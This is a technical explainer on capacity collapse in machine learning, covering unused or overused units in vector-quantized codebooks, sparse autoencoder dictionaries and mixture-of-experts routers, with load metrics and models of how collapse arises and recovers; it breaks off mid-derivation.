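# Capacity collapse in codebooks, sparse dictionaries and expert routers

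## How codebooks, dictionaries and expert layers select a few units from many

Capacity collapse is a training failure in which a neural network ends up making little use of some of its parts. It affects components that store many learned parts and apply only a few of them to each input. The codebook of a vector-quantized (VQ) model is a list of vectors, one of which stands in for each patch of an image or slice of a sound. The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a list of directions, a few of which add up to an approximation of another network's internal state. The experts of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer are subnetworks, a few of which process each token (a word or piece of a word) in a large language model. Researchers in different fields developed these components for unrelated purposes, and each field has its own name for the failure: codebook collapse in VQ models, dead features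 in SAEs and routing collapse in MoE layers.

The general word for a code, a dictionary entry or an expert is a *unit*. In outline all three components do the same thing with their units. They give each unit a score for the current input $x$, keep a small set $S(x)$ of units, and add up what those units supply:

$$y(x)=\sum_{i\in S(x)} g_i(x)\,v_i(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the contribution of unit $i$ and $g_i$ is its weight. In a codebook, $S(x)$ holds a single unit, $v_i$ is a stored vector and the weight is always 1. In a dictionary, $v_i$ is a stored direction and the weight depends on the input. In an expert layer, $v_i$ is the output of a small network. *RQ-MoE* (2026), a paper on compressing vectors, makes a similar comparison, treating the choice of the nearest code as a kind of routing and the chosen code as a single expert.

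The sum runs only over $S(x)$, so a unit outside that set, whether a code or an expert, has no effect on the output for that input. The output error on that input therefore gives the unit no gradient (the signal training uses to adjust parameters).

### Codebooks

The standard VQ model is the VQ-VAE of van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. An encoder network turns an image into a grid of vectors. The model replaces each vector $z_e(x)$ with the nearest of its $K$ codes $e_1,\dots,e_K$, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from the replacements:

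$$z_q(x)=e_k,\qquad k=\arg\min_j \lVert z_e(x)-e_j\rVert$$

The score is closeness, and selection keeps the single best code.

This rule makes training difficult because a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the nearest code unchanged, but at a boundary the choice jumps to another code. No useful gradient passes through such a step. The usual solution is the *straight-through estimator*, which copies the gradient at the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output during the backward pass. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) remarks that this gives a biased estimate of the encoder's gradient but works anyway.

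The copied gradient bypasses the codebook, however, so the reconstruction error teaches the codes nothing. They need a term of their own. Written as a quantity to minimize, the full loss is

$$L=-\log p(x\mid z_q(x))+\lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e(x)]-e_k\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert z_e(x)-\mathrm{sg}[e_k]\rVert^2$$

where sg, for "stop gradient", marks a quantity that the backward pass treats as a constant. The first term is the reconstruction loss, which trains the encoder and decoder. The second, the *codebook loss*, pulls the chosen code toward the encoder output. The third, the *commitment loss*, pulls the encoder output toward the chosen code, because otherwise the encoder's outputs could grow faster than the codes could follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 and found that results hardly changed anywhere between 0.1 and 2.0.

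Only $e_k$ appears in this loss, so the other $K-1$ codes stay where they are. This is close to K-means, a clustering method that assigns each point to its nearest center and then moves each center to the mean of its points. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) describes a VQ codebook as exactly this problem, solved while the encoder keeps changing the points, and adds that such codebooks are known to leave many codes unused.

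Codebooks can be used to compress data and to generate it. In one of the 2017 experiments, a color image of 128 by 128 pixels became a 32-by-32 grid of codes from a codebook of 512, which takes about 43 times fewer bits. A second network then learned which grids are likely, so it could generate new images by generating codes. The same method worked for speech and video, and image generators still use codes as "visual tokens".

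Builders want large codebooks because a token chosen from $K$ codes can carry up to $\log_2 K$ bits (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026, *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*). A codebook of 512 codes allows 9 bits per token, and one of 16,384 allows 14. But if the model uses only 512 of the 16,384 codes, each token still carries at most 9 bits.

### Sparse dictionaries

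A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for interpreting another model. Its input $x$ is a vector of activations, the numbers that a trained network computes at some layer for one token. The individual coordinates of this vector are hard to interpret. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, one for each concept. The SAE is meant to recover those directions.

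Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as an encoder and a decoder:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder produces one score per dictionary entry. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each positive score $z_i$ multiplies its entry's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the sum approximates $x$. An entry together with its activation $z_i$ is a *latent*. The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets.

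Nothing so far makes the result sparse. There are three common ways to do that, which Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, set side by side:

- A ReLU SAE adds a penalty on the size of the activations, so the loss is $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active, at the cost of shrinking the activations that remain.
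- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. It needs no penalty, and its main loss is the reconstruction error alone.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and keeps a score only if it clears that latent's threshold. The number of active latents can therefore differ from token to token.

Suppose four latents score 5, 2, 0.5 and −1. ReLU keeps the first three. TopK with $k=1$ keeps only the first. JumpReLU with thresholds of 1, 3, 0.2 and 1 keeps the first and the third, and drops the second even though its score is higher than the third's.

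In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained the best-known large dictionaries, which are SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. (Their penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector, so the SAE can't reduce the penalty by combining tiny activations with very long vectors.) They found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and errors in code. A latent can be used to change the model's output as well as to label a concept. When they set the code-error latent to a large negative value on a program that contained a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug.

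The case for very large dictionaries is that most concepts are rare. Templeton and colleagues compared how often a concept occurs in the training text with whether the dictionary had a latent for it. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was a little below one over the number of live latents, which excludes dead entries. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents to get its own.

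### Expert layers

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) introduced the modern MoE layer in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. It holds $n$ experts $E_1,\dots,E_n$, usually with the same architecture but separate weights, and a *router* that scores them. In the simplest router, each expert has one weight vector $w_i$, and its score for the token vector $x$ is the logit $h_i=w_i\cdot x$. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest logits, turns those logits into weights $g_i(x)$, called gates, and returns $\sum_i g_i(x)E_i(x)$ over the kept experts. The other experts do not run, which saves computation.

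Gates are usually computed with a softmax or a sigmoid. A softmax divides $\exp(h_i)$ by the sum of these exponentials over the competing experts, so the gates add up to 1 and raising one expert's logit lowers the other experts' gates. A sigmoid, $1/(1+\exp(-h_i))$, maps each logit independently to a value between 0 and 1, and the layer often then rescales the selected gates to add up to 1.

The order of selection and softmax also matters. Shazeer and colleagues selected $k$ experts first, then took the softmax over only those experts' logits. With $k>1$, the resulting gates depend on the router's weights. With $k=1$, the softmax has a single entry and always equals 1, whatever the logit, so the router can learn nothing from it. Designs that run one expert per token therefore usually take the softmax over all experts before selecting one.

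The experts and router in an MoE layer learn from the whole model's loss, not from a reconstruction target. In a language model, that loss is the error in predicting the next token. Most builders add either a balancing loss or a balancing bias on the router's scores to spread tokens across the experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes both methods.

Builders want many experts because the arithmetic per token grows with $k$ while the number of parameters grows with $n$. In one of the 2017 tests, every model used about 8 million multiply-and-add operations per token. The version with 4,096 experts, four of them active, had a 24% lower test perplexity (the standard measure of error in predicting text) than models without the large set of experts. According to Li's (2026) survey, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*,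 the current model Kimi K2 has 384 routed experts per layer and uses 8 of them on each token, so about 33 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters are active at a time. All the parameters still have to be in memory, where an expert that never runs takes up as much room as one that does.

### Three kinds of failure

A unit is *dead* if no input in a stated window selects it. A latent that fires at random, on average once in 10 million tokens, has about a 37% chance of not firing in a window of 10 million tokens and being recorded as dead. Templeton and colleagues used a window of that size. Other papers use different definitions. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, counts latents that fire on neither its training documents nor its training queries. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also includes latents whose activation is merely close to zero.

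In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data, some latents counted as dead still fired, but far too rarely for the window to catch. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested 1,850 latents that a public catalogue classed as dead in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, by feeding the model prompts written to activate them. The prompts activated 62% of the latents from the residual stream (the running state that passes from layer to layer) and 9.1% of those from the MLP blocks inside the layers. Many latents that look dead therefore seem to lack only the right inputs, though it is unclear whether any input would activate the remaining MLP latents.

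**Units used on almost everything.** A code that replaces every patch of every image transmits no information. An SAE latent is usually called *dense* if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. The survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses "routing collapse" for a router that sends all tokens to a few experts and leaves the others undertrained. Terminology is also imprecise here. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports an SAE in which a small set of latents fired on every example, and describes the problem as one of "dead" features.

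The selection rule determines how closely overuse of some units is tied to disuse of others. In a codebook, a TopK SAE or an ordinary MoE layer, every input selects exactly $k$ units. The total number of selections is therefore fixed, so if one unit is selected more often, others must be selected less often. ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries don't fix the number of active latents per input, so one latent can become dense without reducing the use of any other.

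**Some units are used but have little effect.** Two codes can be nearly identical. Two experts can learn nearly the same function, and Li describes how models with a few large experts tend to relearn common abilities in each one. An expert can also receive many tokens with tiny gate values, so Shazeer and colleagues distinguish the number of examples an expert gets from the total weight it gets. A latent might respond reliably to some pattern but play no part in what the model does next, as Templeton and colleagues concede. A whole codebook can be in use but have a low *effective dimension*, meaning that its vectors vary along only a few directions.

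Counting selections cannot detect any of this, and it is not always clear what to treat as waste. The smallest of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had one San Francisco latent, the next had two and the largest had eleven. The extra latents could be duplicates or could capture finer detail, and the only way to tell is to check when each one fires.

### Measuring use

The *load* of a unit is the share of inputs that select it. If each input selects $k$ units, the loads add up to $k$. MoE papers usually define load as the share of routed slots instead, as *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) does, so the loads add up to 1. Here $p_i$ is the load of unit $i$ as a share of routed slots and $N$ is the number of units, so the mean load is $1/N$.

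Take eight units with loads of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 and four zeros.

| Measure | Definition | In the example | If all eight were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | Fraction of units selected at least once | 50% | 100% |
| Perplexity of usage | $2^{H}$, with $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$ | about 3.4 | 8 |
| MaxVio | (largest load − mean load) / mean load | 3 | 0 |
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation of the loads / mean load | about 1.3 | 0 |

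The entropy $H$ is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 2 × 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits (zero loads add nothing), and $2^{1.75}$ is about 3.4, so the layer's choices are as varied as if it used 3.4 units equally. This is the formula for a language model's perplexity, applied to loads instead of words, and here a high value is better. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines it with natural logarithms and a power of $e$, which gives the same number.

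MaxVio, short for maximal violation, matters most to engineers because the other experts have to wait for the busiest one. The mean load is 0.125 and the largest is 0.5, which exceeds the mean by three times the mean, so MaxVio is 3. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, takes every unit into account. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.21875. Dividing by eight and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.165, so the coefficient of variation is 1.32. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead, and would report 1.41.

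Utilization is the easiest of these metrics to inflate. Moving 0.004 of the load from the busiest unit to the four idle ones, 0.001 each, raises utilization from 50% to 100% but perplexity only from 3.4 to 3.5. Full utilization reported without perplexity therefore shows only that every unit was selected at least once.

None of the measures has an agreed threshold for collapse. *Beyond Independent Optimization* (2026), a survey of models for small devices, flags an expert whose share of tokens falls below $k/N$, which is 3.125% for 64 experts with two active. It treats the flag as a reason to investigate further, since "collapse" covers different things with different thresholds. This caution is sensible because $k/N$ is the average share, so some expert will fall below it unless the loads are exactly equal.

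### How large the problem has been

In a 2026 toy test of codebooks, Fang, Guo and colleagues scattered codes over one disk and data points over another of the same size. With the disks far apart, only 2% of the codes were the nearest to any data point, and the perplexity was 3.8. With the disks aligned, utilization was 100%. The test involved no network, so it shows how severely a mismatch between codes and data can reduce codebook use, not how much it typically does in trained models.

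For expert layers, *Beyond Independent Optimization* cites a 2026 finding by Sha that roughly one-third of the sparse layers drift toward sending everything to a single expert when balancing is weak. Deployed models normally have balancing, so this finding is closer to a description of the failure that balancing limits than of how those models behave.

The most quoted figure for dead units comes from SAEs and is now out of date. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists 64.7% of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest 2024 dictionary as dead. Templeton and colleagues, who built the dictionary, reported "roughly" 65%, measured over a sample of 10 million tokens. In their two smaller dictionaries, about 2% of 1 million latents and 35% of 4 million were dead.

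The number of live latents still rose as the dictionaries grew, from about 1 million to 2.7 million to 12 million, but the largest dictionary was a very inefficient way to get more of them. *ELROND* (2026), which trains SAEs on gradients from an image generator, found the same pattern at a much smaller scale. As the dictionary grew from 2,048 entries to 65,536, the share in use fell from 73.1% to 14.1%, while the number in use rose from 1,497 to 9,228.

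Dead latents are much less common in some recent work. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents, and recorded at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 over a window of 10 million activations. Its dictionaries are about 2,000 times smaller than Anthropic's, so the comparison overstates the improvement. Many latents can still die when training does nothing to prevent it. In *Explanations that Transfer*, 29.4% of latents were dead in an SAE with 9,216 latents trained on text embeddings from Google's Gemini, and a similar auxiliary loss reduced that to 0.4%.

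## The view that collapse is a feedback loop between selection and learning

The oldest explanation for unused units is a loop between selection and learning, called *selection feedback*. When the selection rule picks a unit, the unit learns from the input, so it fits similar inputs better and is picked more often. Units that aren't picked learn nothing, which makes them less likely to be picked later. Selection feedback is an attractive candidate for a common cause because it needs only a step that selects a few units and training that reaches only those units, and codebooks, dictionaries and expert layers have both.

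The feedback loop combines two claims. The first, that a unit which is never selected never learns, follows almost directly from the training rule. The second, that being selected makes a unit more likely to be selected again, is much harder to establish because it depends on what the unit learns when it is selected.

### Units that never win

Rumelhart and Zipser (1986), in *Competitive Learning*, a book version of their 1985 paper, studied small networks whose units compete for each input. An input was a pattern of lines that were either on or off. Each unit had a total weight of 1 to spread over the lines, and the unit with the most weight on the active lines won. Only the winner learned:

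$$\Delta w_{ij}=\begin{cases} g\left(\dfrac{c_{ik}}{n_k}-w_{ij}\right) & \text{if unit } j \text{ wins on pattern } k\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if it loses}\end{cases}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from line $i$ to unit $j$, $c_{ik}$ is 1 if line $i$ is on in pattern $k$ and 0 otherwise, $n_k$ is the number of lines on in that pattern, and $g$ is the learning rate. The winning unit's weights move a fraction $g$ of the way toward the pattern, similar to how the codebook loss pulls the chosen code toward the encoder's output.

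The problem appeared in experiments with pairs of letters drawn on a 7 by 14 grid. The letters covered little of the grid, so many input lines were never active. By chance, one unit could start with most of its weight on those inactive lines while another had its weight on lines that all the letters shared. The first unit would then lose every time, so its weights would never change.

They tried two fixes. In "leaky learning", the losing units also move toward the pattern, at about a tenth of the winner's rate. The other fix gives each unit a threshold that falls when the unit loses and rises when it wins, so that a unit that keeps losing eventually wins. (This threshold led to the "conscience" rule that DeSieno later proposed in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning*.) Both fixes worked about equally well, so it was enough to break the loop either at learning, by letting losing units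 learn, or at selection, by letting a unit win before it has learned. The loop explains why the unit stayed dead, but the unit's bad starting position was due to chance.

The same experiments give much less support to the idea that winners keep winning more. In a simpler test, where each pattern was a pair of neighboring points on a 4-by-4 grid, two units ended up dividing the patterns about equally. Rumelhart and Zipser showed mathematically why units with the same total weight should do so. A unit that wins many different patterns moves toward their average, so it fits each one less closely and another unit can win some of them. Winning is therefore partly self-limiting when units are stored vectors. A code can easily stay dead forever, but this kind of learning gives little reason to expect a few codes to win all the patterns.

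### Experts that win more and more

An expert is a whole network, so it can improve on many kinds of token at once without averaging them. This makes it more plausible that one expert's lead would keep growing. Shazeer and colleagues found that their router converged to giving large weights to the same few experts. They called the imbalance self-reinforcing because the favored experts train faster, which leads the router to select them even more. They credit Eigen and colleagues with describing the same effect in 2013.

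They also measured how much the imbalance hurt the model. With 256 experts, four of them active on each token, and no balancing penalty, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the mean load. The coefficient of variation was 3.01, the same as if the layer used about 25 of its 256 experts equally and never used the others (256 divided by 1 + 3.01²). Test perplexity was 39.8, compared with 35.6 or 35.7 with any of the penalties they tried. A balanced model with only 32 experts reached 39.7, so the imbalance removed roughly the whole benefit of having 256 experts instead of 32.

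Shazeer and colleagues normally set the router's weights to zero at the start, so that random noise makes the choices and the loads begin about equal. If the run without a penalty also started that way, its imbalance must have grown during training rather than come from a bad start. This is some of the better evidence for selection feedback, but it doesn't isolate the mechanism, because the router and the experts were learning together. A version with frozen experts would have shown how much of the imbalance the router produces alone.

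*Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop in image classifiers. Random weights and random first batches give the experts unequal scores before the first training step, and the experts that get more inputs early on also get more informative updates. In a layer with eight experts, a standard balancing penalty did not prevent collapse in either normal training or adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model. The loop depends on selected experts becoming better, and some did in the adversarial runs, where the penalty concentrated training on a few overused experts. Some of those experts resisted attacks better on their own than the complete model did with its router.

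### Is a router a competitive learner?

*Sparse Mixture of Experts as Unified Competitive Learning* (Do, Le and Tran, 2025) makes the connection to the 1985 work explicit. It treats the rows of the router's weight matrix, one for each expert, as the competing vectors. It describes ordinary routing as "horizontal" competition, in which experts compete for a token. In some models, each expert chooses its tokens instead, which the paper describes as "vertical" competition because the tokens compete for a place with the expert.

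Their own method averages the two kinds of score and keeps the best token–expert pairs. On a set of sentence-similarity tasks, it raised the score of DeepSeekMoE-16B, an open language model, from 50.1% to 64.3% without retraining. This large gain is weak evidence about collapse, because a finished model is no longer learning and so has no feedback loop to interrupt. The comparison with competitive learning is also convincing only if a winning row moves toward the token it has won.

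Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show that it does move along the token's direction. The router's logit for expert $i$ is $h_i=w_i\cdot x$, so the gradient on the row $w_i$ must be some number times $x$. The first weight matrices inside the expert also multiply $x$. If $u_{i,k}$ is one of their rows, then

$$\nabla_{w_i}L=\alpha_i\,x,\qquad \nabla_{u_{i,k}}L=\delta_{i,k}\,x$$

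where $\alpha_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ are single numbers. During training, the router's row and the expert's input weights therefore add up the same tokens, with different coefficients. An expert that the router leaves out gets neither update. (That is strictly true if the softmax covers only the selected experts. A softmax over all experts passes some gradient to the other router rows through its denominator, though still none to the unselected experts themselves.)

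The trained models they examined fit this account. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, run on 1,000 Wikipedia titles, a higher router score went with a stronger response in the expert's first layer. In OLMoE they also removed the router's direction from the selected experts' inputs, one layer at a time, while keeping the choice of experts fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction did.

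A more direct test replaced the learned router with something close to the 1985 learning rule. Each expert kept a running average of the tokens it had received, and each token went to the experts with the most similar averages. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, training perplexity rose only from 15.01 to 15.40, so a competitive learner can route almost as well as a learned router. Loads stayed very even (MaxVio was 0.037 with the running averages and 0.084 with the learned router). But both versions used balancing biases, so the test can't show whether the running-average router would collapse without them.

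In Rumelhart and Zipser (1985), the winner always moved toward the pattern, but here the coefficient $\alpha_i$ can have either sign. The router's row moves toward a token when that reduces the loss, and away from it when moving toward it would increase the loss. If an expert handles its tokens badly, its scores on those tokens should therefore fall. Winning reinforces itself only as long as the expert does better than the alternatives it can be compared with.

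The same algebra applies to a sparse autoencoder, where the gradient on an active latent's encoder row points along the (shifted) activation vector. But the latents of a ReLU dictionary, unlike those of a TopK dictionary, don't compete for a fixed number of places, so only the claim about units that never win easily applies to them.

Balancing losses interfere with this learning in a way that resembles leaky learning, because they give every router row a gradient on every token. Ahrac and colleagues compared a model with a balancing loss to one with balancing biases. The average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with the biases, depending on the layer. DeSieno similarly objected that leaky learning distorts the units' regions toward the average of all inputs. The comparison between the two models is confounded, though, because the one with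 the balancing loss also had a penalty on the size of the router's scores. On any one token, that penalty pushes all the rows the same way, whereas the balancing loss pushes some toward the token and others away from it, so the penalty may account for part of the similarity.

### A model with two experts

How strong does the feedback have to be before an even split breaks down? Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, answers this for a very simple router with two experts. Each expert has a score $r_i$, which stands for the router's general preference for it. At every step the router picks an expert at random, with softmax probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ at temperature $T$ (a higher temperature makes the choice more even). The chosen expert's score gets a boost of strength $a$, and both scores decay at a forgetting rate $\lambda$.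 If the steps are small, the average motion is

$$\dot r_i=a\,p_i-\lambda r_i+b_i$$

where the dot means rate of change and $b_i$ is any standing advantage, for example from the data.

Only the difference $y=r_1-r_2$ affects the load. For two experts, $p_1-p_2$ equals $\tanh(y/2T)$, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\dot y=a\tanh\frac{y}{2T}-\lambda y+h,\qquad h=b_1-b_2$$

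Suppose that neither expert has a standing advantage, so $h=0$. Reinforcement drives the scores apart and forgetting pulls them back together. When $y$ is small, $\tanh(y/2T)$ is close to $y/2T$, so

$$\dot y\approx\left(\frac{a}{2T}-\lambda\right)y$$

A small lead shrinks if $a$ is below $2\lambda T$ and grows if $a$ is above it.

With $\lambda=0.1$ and $T=1$, the threshold is 0.2. At $a=0.15$, a small lead shrinks at a rate of 0.025 and the load returns to an even split. At $a=0.3$, the lead grows at first at a rate of 0.05, then slows as the S-curve flattens, and stops growing where $0.3\tanh(y/2)=0.1y$, at $y\approx2.58$. One expert, determined by chance, then has about 93% of the load and the other has 7%.

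Above the threshold, the load also depends on its history (hysteresis). Suppose expert 1 has its 93% and the data gradually shift to favor expert 2, so that $h$ becomes negative. According to the equation, expert 1's share falls only to about 79% by the time $h$ reaches −0.0415. Just beyond that value the equilibrium disappears, and expert 1's share drops to about 4%. If $h$ then returns to zero, expert 2 keeps 93%, and $h$ would have to rise above +0.0415 for expert 1 to regain the larger share. A temporary bias early in training could therefore cause a collapse that persists after the bias is gone.

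A balancing penalty of strength $\rho$ reduces the effective reinforcement to $a-\rho$. To make an even split stable again, $\rho$ has to be at least $a-2\lambda T$, which is 0.1 in the example. A penalty half that strong still leaves a split of about 86% to 14%.

Weak penalties had even less effect in Kiselev's test with hard routing, in which the expert with the higher score takes the whole token. Two linear experts had to fit a curve with a jump in the middle, and a fixed bias favored one of them. Weak penalties barely changed the final load, but above a certain strength the load became much more even and the error fell. A likely reason is that the penalty acts on the router's average probabilities, while the load depends only on which expert scores higher. Lowering one expert's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 on every token would remove much of the penalty without changing any assignments.

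Shazeer and colleagues, by contrast, got nearly even loads from the weakest penalty they tried, with the busiest expert at 1.37 times the mean. Penalty strengths in the two papers are on different scales, and the situations also differ. Kiselev's penalty had to overcome a permanent bias. If the routers in Shazeer and colleagues' test began with even loads, the penalty there only had to keep them even.

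Kiselev's model assumes reinforcement. The winning expert always gains, scores don't depend on the token, and the experts don't learn. The model therefore shows that steady reinforcement is enough to produce collapse, but not that training provides it. Ahrac and colleagues' gradients suggest that training reinforces the favored expert only while that expert is useful.

Another difficulty for the feedback view is that the model predicts collapse is less likely in layers with more units. With $N$ experts, an even split becomes unstable only above $a=N\lambda T$, because the extra selection probability an expert gets from a small lead is proportional to $1/N$. For $\lambda=0.1$ and $T=1$, the threshold is 0.2 with two experts and 25.6 with 256. In practice, however, large codebooks tend to collapse more than small ones, and the larger of Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries had a higher share of dead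 latents.

Part of this conflict arises because the threshold is the point where a *small* lead starts to grow. If one expert is already far ahead and the other 255 are level, the same equations let it keep most of the load once $a$ exceeds about 0.86. In a large layer, then, the loop can maintain a collapse much more easily than it can start one, and something else may have to provide the initial lead. But 0.86 is still higher than the 0.2 needed with two experts, so the model gives no reason why larger sets should do worse.

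### How a suppressed expert recovers

Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, derive the router's dynamics from the gradient of a squared error instead of assuming reinforcement. They ask how long an expert with a very small probability takes to recover once a higher probability is warranted.

Take two experts, and let $p$ be the probability of the suppressed one. Let $\Delta$ be its advantage, meaning how much the loss would fall for each unit of probability moved to it from its rival. Under ordinary gradient descent in very small steps,

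$$\dot p=2p^2(1-p)^2\Delta$$

The probability appears squared because the softmax weakens the signal twice. The expert's output enters the mixture with weight $p$, so when $p$ is tiny, the gradient on the expert's logit is proportional to $p$. When the logit moves, the resulting change in $p$ is again proportional to $p$.

Xu and colleagues compare this ordinary flow with one in which the factor $p(1-p)$ appears only once, $\dot p=p(1-p)\Delta$, as happens in some other optimization methods. If the advantage stays roughly constant, climbing from a starting probability $\varepsilon$ to a fixed level takes time of order $1/\varepsilon$ under the ordinary flow and of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ under the other. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the times are of order 10,000 and 9. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller makes the first time about ten times longer but adds only about 2.3 to the second.

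This gives selection feedback a second way to persist. Even an expert that has become the better choice can wait a very long time, because its low probability hides its advantage from the router. The slow rate is not universal, however. With more than two experts, the suppressed probability $x$ follows

$$\dot x=x(1-x)^2\left[\Lambda+x\,(1+\lVert w\rVert^2)\,\Delta\right]$$

Here $w$ describes how the remaining probability is spread over the other experts, and $\Delta$ is now the suppressed expert's advantage over their weighted average. The new term $\Lambda$ is positive when the most heavily used experts tend to be the ones that hurt the loss most. As the router takes probability away from them, some of it goes to the suppressed expert, regardless of how well that expert performs. If $\Lambda$ stays clearly positive and outweighs any disadvantage, recovery takes only logarithmic time. With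 two experts, $\Lambda$ is always zero, which is why recovery is slow in that case.

Their result about the final state depends on whether the experts learn. If the experts' outputs stay fixed, the router can drive some probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. If the experts learn, however slowly, every probability ends above zero, because the experts eventually remove the error. Without error the router has no gradient, so its logits stop at finite values, and a softmax of finite logits is never exactly zero. Slow experts can still let a probability fall very low for a long time, but collapse in this model is temporary in the sense that the slide toward zero must stop.

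The proof covers only the narrow case in which all inputs share one target and every expert can produce any output. The minimum probability it guarantees is above zero but can be extremely small, and a top-$k$ layer never runs an expert whose probability is always too low to be among the $k$ highest. A similar problem appeared in Kiselev's hard-routing test, with regions where an unused expert had practically no way to return to use.

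Xu and colleagues also tested recovery in a small language model. The model had six layers of eight experts, sent each token to two experts, and trained on news text without a balancing loss or router noise. In each middle layer, they chose a target expert and lowered its average probability to 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 4%. They then trained two copies from the same state on the same batches, one normally and one with altered router gradients. In the altered copy, they took the gradients from the class of news stories that the target expert had favored most, and replaced those for the target and a leading rival with their average. Stories of that class could then no longer directly push the two router rows apart.

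Both copies ran for 1,024 steps, with a check every 64. An expert counted as recovered when its average probability was at least 5% at two checks in a row. The mean recovery time, counting experts that never recovered as 1,024 steps, was 796 steps in normal training. Averaging the gradients added 44 steps (95% confidence interval 31 to 58, from 16 pairs of runs). With a cap on how many tokens each expert could take, the mean was 810 steps in normal training, and averaging added 59. Averaging also lowered the share of experts that recovered by 8.6 percentage points, both with and without the cap.

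The effect is consistent but small, a delay of roughly 6% to 7%, so other factors must account for most of an expert's recovery. The researchers also suppressed these experts on purpose, and the result does not test whether recovery time grows as $1/\varepsilon$ in a trained network. The normal runs may be more informative than the difference. Without the cap on tokens, their average of 796 steps is possible only if at least a quarter of the suppressed experts recovered before the end. Training included no load balancing, so an expert with a probability of a few percent or less can often escape the loop without help.

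## The view that units start out of reach of the data

The units that never won in Rumelhart and Zipser's letter experiments had bad starting positions by chance. A newer view is that bad starts are systematic, because the data lie in one region and random initialization puts many units somewhere else. On this view, the mismatch determines which units are dead before the first training step, and selection feedback only keeps them dead.

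The view is most developed for SAEs. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same architecture, settings and auxiliary losses on several models. Almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Death rates also ranged from 20% to 80% across the layers of one protein model, ESM3. Since the setup was the same each time, the differences had to come from the activations. In layers with many dead latents, a few coordinates of the activation vector were large and nearly constant on every token.

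### A constant part and a varying part

Before training, an SAE's learned offsets are normally zero, so the score of latent $i$ is just $w_i\cdot x$, where $w_i$ is its row of encoder weights. If $\mu$ is the mean activation over all tokens, the score splits into two parts:

$$w_i\cdot x=\underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{constant}}+\underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{varying}}$$

Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate has 10 added to its score on every input, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 has 10 subtracted. If each weight vector has length 1, the rest of the score varies by only about 1, so the first latent fires on every input and the second on none.

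The balance between the two parts depends on the offset ratio, $\gamma=\lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. Simon and colleagues derive the share of latents that are dead at initialization from $\gamma$ in four steps:

1. Each latent's weights form a random direction of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. The product of such a direction with a fixed vector is approximately normal, with a standard deviation equal to the vector's length divided by $\sqrt d$. Across latents, the constant part therefore has a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$.
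2. By the same argument, the varying part typically has a standard deviation of $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$.
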